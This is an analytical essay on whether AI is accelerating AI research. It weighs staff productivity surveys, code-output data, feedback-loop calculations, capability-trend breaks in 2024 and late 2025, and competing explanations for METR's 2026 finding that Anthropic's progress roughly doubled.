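METR gives several reasons to think that even the answers about value are too high. Its own staff, who know about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could check public work by two of them, and is confident that both overstated their gains. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part, and those who like AI may have been more willing to respond.

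The increase over time may be more reliable than the individual estimates. The median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and twofold for March 2026. If people exaggerate by the same factor for both dates, the rise of about 50 percent in a year is still correct. But respondents gave both answers in 2026, so the 2025 estimate depends on memory.

Anthropic's staff report being about four times as productive on average with AI as without it, according to the company's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document on the model's abilities and risks. METR describes the survey behind this figure as a poll of 130 people on Slack.

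It is unclear what "fourfold" means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers a literal reading, in which Anthropic would be equally happy without AI if every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour. According to the essay, that would be reason to expect powerful AI much sooner.

Anthropic estimates that a fourfold uplift from AI makes its progress less than twice as fast, because promising ideas also need compute for testing. It says that doubling the pace would take an uplift roughly ten times as large, or about 40-fold. If progress follows a power law that fits this figure, the exponent is 0.19, and a fourfold uplift makes progress only 1.3 times as fast.

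METR researcher Kwa (2026) instead uses a rule from Ryan Greenblatt with an exponent of 0.55, under which a fourfold uplift would make progress 2.1 times as fast. Whether Anthropic's staff have already doubled the pace of progress therefore depends as much on this exponent as on the survey.

Anthropic had used an earlier survey in its February 2026 Risk Report to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR found that the survey provided little evidence, objecting to its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and to Anthropic's counting a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests of the model. The later poll on Mythos Preview had a larger sample but still relied on people to judge their own productivity.

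### Counting code

Companies can measure how much of their code AI writes without relying on opinions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* also reports that human review has become the bottleneck. This is an example of *Amdahl's law*, which says that when one step of a process gets faster, the remaining steps limit how fast the whole process can go. Claude's share of the code had passed 90 percent by September 2026, according to an Anthropic securities filing.

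Data from other companies also show problems after the code is written. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites figures for 22,000 programmers. Their individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs per programmer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster than those gains.

The amount of code each person produces is more informative than the share written by AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa calculates that if coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI helps with nothing else, this increase would raise the researcher's total output by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

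This result barely depends on how well code can replace other research work. If code replaces other work poorly, researchers will have moved much of their time from coding to other work, so they must code about 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code. If code replaces other work well, they spend most of their time coding and need to be only about five times as fast. Kwa gets an uplift of 2.75 in the first case and 2.91 in the second.

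Kwa's central estimate is lower, at about 2.5, because AI probably helps most with the least important code. AI may also write longer code for the same purpose. In the 2025 trial, programmers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines. Correcting for the middle of that range brings Kwa's estimate down to about 2. Researchers may also produce code because it's fun rather than useful. But any help from AI with reading, planning or writing would raise the estimate.

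Under Greenblatt's rule, a 2.8-fold uplift makes progress 1.8 times as fast. So an eightfold rise in code is compatible with Anthropic's statement that progress had not doubled.

The same method gives a much less certain answer for more recent data. According to the securities filing, daily code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Taking the square root would give an uplift of 6.7, but the result is insensitive to assumptions about substitution only when output has grown about 7.4-fold. At 45-fold, the same range of assumptions gives uplifts from 3.7 to 12. The low end would require people to write code about 550 times as fast, which suggests that much of the new code is padding or code nobody would have bothered to write before.

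### Counting research and computing power

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind this estimate.

AI raters can classify far more work than people could, but they may misjudge who made the decisive contribution. People also find this difficult. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, some Anthropic staff credited it with major research contributions. The company investigated and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, and that in some cases the model had carried out a plan a person had specified.

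If Claude took over 26 percent of the work that people would otherwise have done, and supervising it took no time, the same staff could do about 1.35 times as much (1/0.74). The gain could be smaller if Claude leads work that nobody would have prioritized, or larger if it also speeds up the work that people lead. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic considered its research significantly faster with AI, but not yet twice as fast.

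Over the six months to July 2026, the share of OpenAI's research compute used to run AI for internal coding grew 100-fold. Chips running coding agents can't be used for experiments, so OpenAI must have thought the agents were worth more than the experiments they displaced. But the starting share must have been below 1 percent, and OpenAI didn't say how far below.

Cunningham and colleagues weight each research input by its share of spending, assuming that companies spend efficiently. Under this rule, if the share of research spending used to run coding agents rose from 0.05 to 5 percent, the extra agents would add only about 5 percent to research effort, before subtracting the experiments they displaced. The calculation leaves out improvements in the agents themselves.

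OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had worked less in total than the people. An agent's hour isn't equivalent to a person's, since an agent can do a day's work in minutes or spend hours on a dead end.

The agents also still depended on people. More than half of the tasks they completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of their output was high-level planning. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since the start of 2025, but OpenAI's compute had also grown significantly, so agents may not account for the whole increase. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures.

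### From a fourfold uplift to a loop gain

Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold for a self-sustaining loop at a 15 percent increase in research effort per ECI point, and they calculate that a fourfold uplift corresponds to 9 percent per point. The loop gain can be calculated from the same inputs.

They set r to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and the main research inputs each grew about threefold a year. They assume that a tenfold rise in algorithmic efficiency improves capability as much as ten times more training compute does, which is about 15 ECI points. That is 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold rise in efficiency, or one unit on a natural logarithmic scale. The threshold is 1/6.5, or 15 percent.

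The 9 percent assumes that uplift rose from nothing to fourfold over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, or by ln 4/16 = 0.087 per point. The loop gain is then

1 × (ln 4/16) × 6.5 = 0.56

In steady growth, a feedback loop this strong would make progress about 2.3 times as fast as it would be without feedback, but the loop couldn't sustain itself. The full speedup would take time to appear, and the loop has not run at this strength for long.

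The result changes considerably with the inputs.

| Change to the calculation | Loop gain | Pace compared with no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| Twofold uplift, the top of METR's survey range | 0.28 | 1.4 times |
| Fourfold uplift, with labor having half the weight in research effort | 0.28 | 1.4 times |
| Twofold uplift and half the weight | 0.14 | 1.2 times |
| Ten times more compute adds 10 ECI points instead of 15 | 0.38 | 1.6 times |
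| Efficiency grows tenfold a year, so r is 2.1 | 1.2 | Self-sustaining |

The increase in research effort per point is the weakest input, and Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence for it. The fourfold productivity uplift is self-reported, and part of it may come from better tools and greater use of AI rather than more capable models. The survey was also about Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

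Averaging over 16 points could also hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold uplift came from the last nine points, each would have added about 15 percent, and the loop would already be at the threshold. The value of r is also uncertain, because the threefold growth in efficiency is an estimate from 2024 and the figure for growth in research effort leaves out work AI has done since then.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating the increase per ECI point without surveys. Older data on the trade-off between training and running models imply that one extra point is equivalent to running 16 to 35 percent more AI researchers. How much this adds to total research effort depends on the share of research spending that goes to running AI, which the companies don't publish.

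If the share were 10 percent, the loop gain would be only 0.1 to 0.2. With r at 1, the loop would sustain itself only if running AI took up at least half of research spending. This estimate is also rough because it combines two studies that used different tasks and older models.

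## The 2024 speed-up in capability measures

If AI speeds up its own improvement, capability scores should eventually rise faster. Scores started rising faster in 2024, but AI systems could do very little research at the time, so the episode is a useful control case that shows how much progress can speed up for other reasons.

### Fitting the break

Epoch AI tracked the highest ECI score to date across 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, which gave 17 data points. It fitted two connected straight lines to these points, trying 5,000 possible dates for where the lines meet. The best fit put that date at April 8, 2024. The highest score rose by 8.3 points per year before then and 15.5 points per year afterward, or 1.85 times as fast.

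A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI compared them using two standard measures that penalize extra adjustable numbers. Both favored the bent line, by factors of about 14 and 6. The bent line also won in 80 to 90 percent of 2,000 random resamples of the data. This is fairly good evidence of a speed-up, but the speed-up's size and date are uncertain. The 90 percent intervals are 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the size and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

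Epoch AI found a similar break in METR's time horizon, which began growing 40 percent faster in October 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures by fitting eight kinds of curve to the data up to a given date, checking how well each predicted the next six months, then moving the date forward and repeating. Progress had sped up on the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. On all three, the best predictions came from fitting separate lines to *reasoning models* (which work through a problem in writing before they answer) and to other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

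The fourth measure, based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no speed-up. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their recent training on such conditions. But the WeirdML data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a speed-up.

In data from September 2026, Epoch AI found that the highest score among reasoning models had risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. The highest score among other models rose by 6 points a year between March 2023 and February 2025.

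### How acceleration depends on the scale

Whether progress is accelerating can depend on the units used to measure it. Suppose each year's new model has four times the time horizon of the last and four times the odds of solving a task on a fixed test.

| Year | Time horizon in minutes | Doublings of the time horizon since year 0 | Tasks solved on a fixed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
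| 1 | 40 | 2 | 80% |
| 2 | 160 | 4 | 94% |
| 3 | 640 | 6 | 98% |

Progress accelerates in minutes, is steady in doublings and slows down in tasks solved, although the models are the same in every column.

Some claims hold on any scale that ranks the models in the same order. All three columns rank the models the same way and give the same date for when models first reached a given level. If two companies went from the same starting level to the same final level, all three columns would also show the same company improving faster.

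The comparison of 14 points with 6 doesn't meet that condition, because the two groups of record-setting models overlap by only about one point. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, scored 136.6 in September 2024, and no non-reasoning model beat that until GPT-4.5, five and a half months later. Unlike the ratio of 14 to 6, that lead doesn't depend on the scale.

A sudden break also survives a change of scale, as long as the conversion between the scales is smooth. If C is capability on one scale and F(C) is the same capability on another, then

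speed on the new scale = F′(C) × speed on the old scale

If the pace doubles suddenly, C hardly changes during the doubling, so F′(C) stays the same and the pace also doubles on the new scale. During a gradual acceleration, C rises, and F′(C) may fall just enough to cancel the speed-up on that scale. The ECI data are too sparse to show whether the 2024 change was sudden.

### Whether capability has a natural unit

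Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has units of constant size like degrees Celsius. The size of an ECI point depends on an assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve as capability rises, only shifted or stretched. On a typical benchmark, a rise from 50 to 88 percent therefore counts for twice as many ECI points as a rise from 27 to 50 percent. Nobody has an independent measure of capability that could confirm the assumption.

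The time horizon has a familiar unit, but Lewis points out that treating it as proportional to capability leads to odd conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. Measured in minutes, that update was a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined. On the ECI, it was a gain of 5 points, or about four months of progress at the recent pace.

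Epoch AI says the ECI is linear in theory, so a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, and changes in slope show progress speeding up or slowing down. It adds that other things people care about don't necessarily rise in proportion to the ECI. Lewis concedes that replacing the S-shaped curve with another plausible one wouldn't change the broad picture much. The choice of curve is therefore unlikely to explain a near-doubling of the pace.

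Lewis's more serious objection is that the benchmarks changed at about the same time as the models. Many new ones appeared around 2024, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models do best. Scores on benchmarks released since then are also about 1.5 times as sensitive to small gains in capability as scores on older ones. The ECI calculation allows for differences in sensitivity but can't fully correct for a shift in which skills the benchmarks test.

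The time horizon may have a similar problem, because METR combines a set of very short tasks with sets of longer ones. Lewis finds that the trend bends at about the point where models have mastered the short tasks. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady progress would look like a speed-up from that point on. The break in the time horizon would then not confirm the break in the ECI, because both would share a flaw. WeirdML is a single benchmark, so its lack of a break fits this explanation, but it also fits Epoch AI's explanation that training had focused on other things. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive.

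Changes in the tests can't explain the whole difference between reasoning models and others. OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o in November 2024 and the reasoning model o1 four weeks later. On the same METR tasks, GPT-4o had an average score of 41 percent and a time horizon of 9 minutes, while o1 scored 56 percent and had a time horizon of 39 minutes. The choice of tasks may have exaggerated the size of the improvement, but o1 was clearly better at these tasks.

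Forecasters can also avoid some of the problem by tracking algorithmic efficiency instead. It is hard to measure for other reasons, but it is a ratio of two amounts of compute, so it doesn't depend on how far apart models' ECI scores are.

### New training from a low base

The most likely cause of the speed-up is the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. Two of the three measures that sped up consist almost entirely of such problems, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. The earlier comparison of GPT-4o with o1 and o3 also supports this explanation, because the three models have nearly the same pretraining loss but very different capability scores.

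Companies could scale up reinforcement learning quickly because they had been using so little compute for it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, used about 10 percent as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. For xAI's Grok 4, released three months later, it estimates between 10 and 100 percent.

Suppose a company increases the compute it uses for reinforcement learning from 1 percent of its pretraining compute to 100 percent. This is a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning, but it only roughly doubles total training compute. Another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would multiply the total by 5.5. Progress can therefore speed up for a while without much extra hardware, but continuing at the same rate soon requires much more.

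Reasoning models also use more compute to answer each question, so some of their higher scores come from this extra compute, which a comparison of training compute leaves out.

Epoch AI's best date for the break is five months before the first reasoning models came out. Part of the mismatch may come from requiring the trend lines before and after the break to meet. In the September 2026 data, the line for reasoning models starts 4.7 points above the line for other models, and would cross it in early February 2024 if extended backwards. If the record had jumped in September 2024 and then risen faster, a fit that didn't allow for jumps would have put the break several months too early.

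But models without long written reasoning also began to improve faster in early 2024, which their average gain of 6 points a year doesn't show. Their highest score rose only from 126.2 to 126.5 in the year after GPT-4's release in March 2023, then by 11 points in the year to February 2025. GPT-4 had been unusually far ahead, so the slow year may partly reflect the time competitors needed to catch up. Developers may also have used more reinforcement learning before they released anything called a reasoning model. Epoch AI acknowledges that the two kinds of model aren't cleanly separated, because developers made several changes to how they trained and ran models within a few months.

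Most of the industry's speed-up also came from OpenAI, which released the first reasoning models. In November 2026, nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running series of forum comments, that Anthropic's models show no comparable speed-up in 2024. Epoch AI's scores support this. OpenAI's best score rose by 2.6 points in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, then by 18.7 points in the next 13 months. Anthropic's rose by about 11 points a year from Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and by about 13 points a year from then until August 2025.

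### Why AI's help is an unlikely cause

The models available while developers were working on the first reasoning models could do very little research on their own. GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 5 minutes, and the best version of GPT-4 Turbo about 9 minutes. Even o1-preview, the first reasoning model METR tested, had a time horizon of only 22 minutes. In METR's trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took longer with AI than without it, even though they were using newer models.

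AI would have needed to help a great deal to cause a break this large. Under Greenblatt's rule for converting uplift into pace, making progress 1.85 times as fast takes a threefold uplift if all progress comes from research. If half came from larger training runs, and those kept growing at their old rate, the uplift would have to be about sixfold. But technical workers whom METR surveyed in 2026 thought AI had raised the value of their work only 1.3-fold in March 2025, almost a year after the break. By the same rule, that uplift would make progress 16 percent faster.

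If general help from AI had caused the speed-up, other companies' research should have sped up too, since they could also buy access to OpenAI's models. Anthropic's steadier record is only weak evidence against that explanation, because OpenAI may have made better use of its own models. According to nostalgebraist, nobody attributed the 2024 break to help from AI, because agents weren't good enough yet.

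AI may still have helped sustain the faster pace. The record kept rising by about 14 points a year until June 2026, even though scaling up reinforcement learning had become more expensive. Larger budgets, better methods or growing help from AI could each explain this.

A break in trend is therefore not enough to show that a feedback loop has started. Checking whether the curve keeps bending wouldn't settle the matter either, because an amplifying loop can also lead to a faster but steady pace. The main reason to reject a loop as the cause in 2024 is separate evidence that AI could do little research at the time. That reason is weaker for the break in Anthropic's scores in late 2025, when its best model could complete tasks that take people almost five hours.

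## What caused the speed-up at Anthropic after October 2025

Anthropic's scores began to rise faster in late 2025, about a year after OpenAI's did. By then AI agents could do useful programming work, so AI help was a plausible cause. METR investigated inside the company and, on November 5, 2026, published its conclusions that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI is probably the main reason. Several writers have since proposed other causes.

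### Eleven weeks of access

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees investigating at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyze data. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

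Anthropic provided data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, training compute, headcount and its staff's use of AI, along with benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. It could refuse individual requests, and midway through it dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

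Anthropic could also remove any non-public information from the published assessment. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress, other intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material. Anthropic's stated reason was that this information could help other developers speed up. Even people who saw the evidence disagreed about it, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

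### How much faster

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR put released and unreleased models on the same timeline by dating each from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum post that redraws METR's chart, gives the recent trend as about 29 points a year. The earlier trend must then have been about 15 points a year.

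Brinsa explains that the confidence interval covers errors in each model's score, but not the choice of which models to include. The result also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed. Different assumptions give speed-up factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well. The scores alone are therefore compatible with both almost no speed-up and nearly a tripling.

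The estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which could make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case comparing its models with theirs could hide some of its progress.

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models also raised Anthropic's estimate to 1.9, from the previously published figure of about 1.7.

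METR's overall judgment also draws on the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Most of the team concluded that progress was about twice as fast as before, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The judgment applies to well-specified tasks with gradable results, and Anthropic's models already solve most of a growing number of benchmarks for such tasks. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. These expectations make it less likely that METR was biased toward finding a speed-up.

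### The case for AI as the main cause

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Its staff reviewed Anthropic's internal records of training compute, which outsiders can't check.

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up as it stood in October 2026. If the pace has doubled, then by this guess progress without AI's added help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. METR therefore thinks that something else may have started the acceleration and that AI now accounts for most of it.

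Readers can't see how METR got to 80 percent. The interviews describe a plausible mechanism but don't quantify it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. dprkay points out that a third researcher preferred an explanation that didn't involve AI, but Anthropic redacted that explanation. Brinsa reports that the staff had no consensus on AI's share.

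Anthropic's staff also used emoji in informal Slack polls to estimate how much the best internal model sped up their own work. The average answer in October was about 12-fold. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and even an accurate figure would be a poor guide to the pace of progress. A 12-fold uplift makes progress 3.9 times as fast with Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, but only 1.6 times as fast with the exponent of 0.19 implied by Anthropic's earlier statements.

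People and AI were doing this research together. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

### Research compute

METR's conclusion about training compute leaves open whether research compute grew faster. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that it probably did, and that accounting for this cuts AI's share of the speed-up to less than half.

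The argument uses a formula from Greenblatt:

speed of software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labor includes people and AI. Suppose AI raises labor to four times its trend level and the company raises research compute to twice its trend. The extra labor multiplies the speed of progress by 4^0.55, or 2.14, and the extra compute multiplies it by 2^0.45, or 1.37. Together they make progress 2.93 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labor accounts for 71 percent of the gain and compute for 29 percent.

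Tadepalli expects compute to rise by more than that. Under the formula, the benefit of one more chip is proportional to (labor/compute)^0.55. If AI quadruples labor, each chip becomes more valuable because researchers have more ideas to test on it. A company that can buy compute at a constant price should keep adding chips until the ratio of labor to compute returns to its original level, which means quadrupling compute too. Labor then accounts for 55 percent of the resulting speed-up and compute for 45 percent.

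Tadepalli applies the split to METR's 80 percent. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, this attributes 44 percent of the speed-up to AI and 36 percent to research compute, and leaves 20 percent unexplained. The calculation assumes that METR credited AI with the gains from the extra compute. If METR had already excluded those gains, dividing its figure would correct for them twice.

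The price of compute is a weak point in the argument. To get more research compute, Anthropic has to rent more chips or take some away from training and from paying customers, and each further chip may cost more than the last. If the company raises compute by less than labor, so that a K-fold rise in labor brings only a K^x-fold rise in compute, labor's part of the gain is

0.55 / (0.55 + 0.45x)

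At x = 1 this is 55 percent. It reaches 80 percent only when x falls to about 0.31, where a fourfold rise in labor brings only a 1.5-fold rise in compute. According to Barlark, a company would choose so small an increase in compute only if the cost of an extra chip rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic has simply been slow to move its chips, because dividing up compute is among the most important decisions at a frontier laboratory.

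The interviews suggest that compute matters. One researcher described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code." But METR foresaw no significant shortage of compute for experiments over the next twelve months. Tadepalli takes this to mean that Anthropic can keep adding research compute. It could also mean that experiments need less compute than the formula assumes, in which case AI would account for more of the speed-up.

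No public figures show how fast Anthropic's research compute has grown. In September 2026, Anthropic proposed that laboratories publish how they allocate compute, and gave a snapshot of its own allocation. A snapshot can't show whether research compute has risen above its earlier trend, so Tadepalli's 36 percent is based on what a well-run company should have done rather than on a record of what Anthropic did.

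### Credit for chips that AI made worth buying

If Anthropic added research compute because AI had made compute more useful, AI could reasonably get credit for both the labor and compute parts of the gain. In the example with fourfold labor and twofold compute, progress was 2.93 times as fast. On this view, AI caused the whole speed-up, because without AI's help Anthropic would have had no reason to buy the extra chips and progress would not have sped up.

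Without the extra chips, however, AI's help would make progress only 2.14 times as fast. This lower number is the relevant one for judging whether AI could keep accelerating on a fixed supply of chips, and for a government considering limits on compute. Tadepalli thinks the argument supports regulating research compute, because a limit would slow progress even if AI were the original reason for buying the chips.

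Anthropic also had reasons to expand that were unrelated to better research tools. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about 10-fold a year, compared with 3- to 4-fold at OpenAI. A company growing that fast would probably have bought more research compute even if its researchers had been no more productive. AI contributed to this part of the gain only by bringing in revenue from customers, which makes it part of the economic loop rather than the research loop.

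### Reinforcement learning, a year late

In a comment from November 2026, nostalgebraist proposes a cause that requires no help from AI. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Both changes were sudden, with fairly straight trend lines before and after. The break at Anthropic appears in Epoch AI's public scores as well as in the AECI, so it doesn't depend on Anthropic's own index or on unreleased models.

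Nostalgebraist argues that progress should now be about four times as fast as before 2024 if AI's help had sped up an industry that had already doubled its pace. Instead, each company has doubled its pace only once. Anthropic is now ahead because it was improving slightly faster than OpenAI before its speed-up and is still slightly faster after it. The simplest explanation would be that Anthropic got the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI did.

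Reinforcement learning can produce gains of this size. Anthropic gained 29 points a year after the break instead of 15, or about 14 extra points in the first year. That is less than the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that 22-point gap to reinforcement learning.

METR has publicly ruled out faster growth in training compute, which includes the compute used for reinforcement learning. That would rule out nostalgebraist's explanation only if it also applied to reinforcement learning compute alone, which can grow from a low base with little effect on the total. METR saw training compute for each area separately but has not published the figures.

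The timing is also awkward for Nostalgebraist's explanation. Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before the break. The explanation therefore works only if Anthropic had the basic method for some time before it used it at large scale or used it well.

Another objection is that if reinforcement learning caused the speed-up, progress should soon slow unless something else takes over. dprkay thinks reinforcement learning already takes up so much of training compute that its share may be impossible to double again. OpenAI's experience suggests the slowdown could take a long time to arrive, since the industry's record kept rising at its faster rate for almost two years after the first reasoning models.

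METR agrees with nostalgebraist that factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025. They disagree about 2026, when METR believes AI became the main cause. The evidence for this change is mostly redacted.

### A jump from one larger model

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, belongs to a family of models larger than Opus, previously the company's top line. By Anthropic's calculation, it scored about 5.8 AECI points above the company's earlier trend. The later Claude Opus 4.7 was only about 1 point above the same trend. This difference looks more like the effect of a larger model than of faster research, which should have helped both models.

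After the jump at Mythos, unreleased models kept improving faster than the old trend, which according to Brinsa made a lasting change in the rate of progress look more plausible to METR. Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looks only at public models could still argue for a single jump, with the same rate of progress before and after.

A one-off jump and a faster trend could both be real. dprkay used Claude to refit METR's chart with a jump at Mythos Preview and a new slope afterwards. The new slope was 1.63 times the old one, and the fit was quite good. AI models can speed up research only after people have had time to use them, so dprkay also tried starting the steeper trend ten weeks after Mythos Preview, which gave a ratio of 1.69. In both versions, part of what METR measured as a change in speed is a one-off gain, but most of the speed-up remains.

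The Opus models complicate this. When fitted separately, Opus and its predecessors show a recent gain of almost 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. If both trends continued, Opus would soon overtake the larger Mythos models. Dprkay suggests that Opus may be catching up because Anthropic can now train it on output from Mythos. Gains from such training end once the smaller models have caught up.

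METR's statement about training compute may not rule out a jump between Opus and Mythos. Mythos Preview could have used about as much compute as the long-run trend predicts, while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 used less. That difference could explain why Mythos was so much better, even if compute didn't grow faster overall.

### What the next scores should look like

The explanations differ in what they imply about future AECI scores.

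| Main cause of the speed-up | What should happen next |
|---|---|
| AI does more of the research | Scores keep rising at least as fast as now, and faster if AI's help grows quickly enough |
| Research compute grew above trend | Scores keep rising quickly only while research compute does |
| Reinforcement learning arrived late | Scores rise in a straight line at the new rate, then slow as reinforcement learning becomes expensive to expand |
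| One larger model family | Scores return to about 15 points a year, starting from a higher level |

A return to the old trend would be the easiest of these to notice, because scores would rise by about 7.5 points over six months instead of 14.5. A steady fast pace would be much harder to tell from one that is still accelerating. If the pace were doubling over a year, scores would rise by about 17 points in the first six months, less than 3 points more than at a constant pace. For comparison, Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for the score of a single model, OpenAI's o1-mini, is 5 points wide.

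The first new score came within weeks. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's data from December 2026 include internal models from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. METR had finished its work by then, so the November score couldn't have influenced its estimate.

The result makes it less likely that progress has fallen back to its old pace, but one model can't establish a trend, and this one might be another jump. The model's pretraining loss was also much lower than that of earlier models. Reinforcement learning happens after pretraining, so late gains from it can't explain that part of the improvement, but more compute, better data, human ideas and AI-assisted research all could.

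### Cotra's extrapolation

If METR is right about the cause, AI must already be speeding up individual researchers by far more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence, estimates by how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Capabilities depend on both algorithms and training compute, so if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast as before to double overall progress. They would have to improve three times as fast if they used to contribute half of all progress, and 2.5 times as fast if they contributed two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

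Labor is in turn only one input to better algorithms. Cotra gives labor and experiment compute equal weight, so the uplift to labor must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or 4- to 9-fold. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so keeping up the pace after several months takes still more labor, and Cotra arrives at an uplift of about 10-fold. This is close to the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported, though both numbers are very rough.

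Tadepalli's argument would lower the required uplift. If algorithms are improving 2.5 times as fast as before and research compute stayed on its old trend, labor has to be 6.3 times as productive, before any allowance for harder problems. If Anthropic instead doubled research compute relative to that trend, labor would have to be only 3.1 times as productive.

Cotra thinks a reasonable default assumption is that AI will speed up researchers more and more as it improves. If the acceleration compounds in this way, Cotra adds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

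A simple example shows how the time could be so short. Suppose a unit is the amount of progress that used to take a year, and the pace is now twice what it was and doubles with every further unit. The next unit takes six months, the one after that three months, then six weeks, and all the units from now on fit within a year. But if each doubling takes three times as much progress as the one before, the first still takes six months, the second nine months and the third more than thirteen. The current pace is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from METR's estimate of it which is closer to the truth.

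The compounding case requires a self-sustaining loop, while an amplifying loop would settle at a faster but steady pace. The staff surveys allow a rough check. Reported uplift rose from about 4-fold in April to 12-fold in October. At its recent rate, the AECI would have risen by about 14.5 points over that period, which implies a 7.6 percent gain in labor per point. This is about half the 15 percent threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculate when the returns to software research, r, are 1. The loop gain would therefore be about 0.5, below the 1 needed for a self-sustaining loop. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, r would be 2.1 and the loop gain would be about 1.

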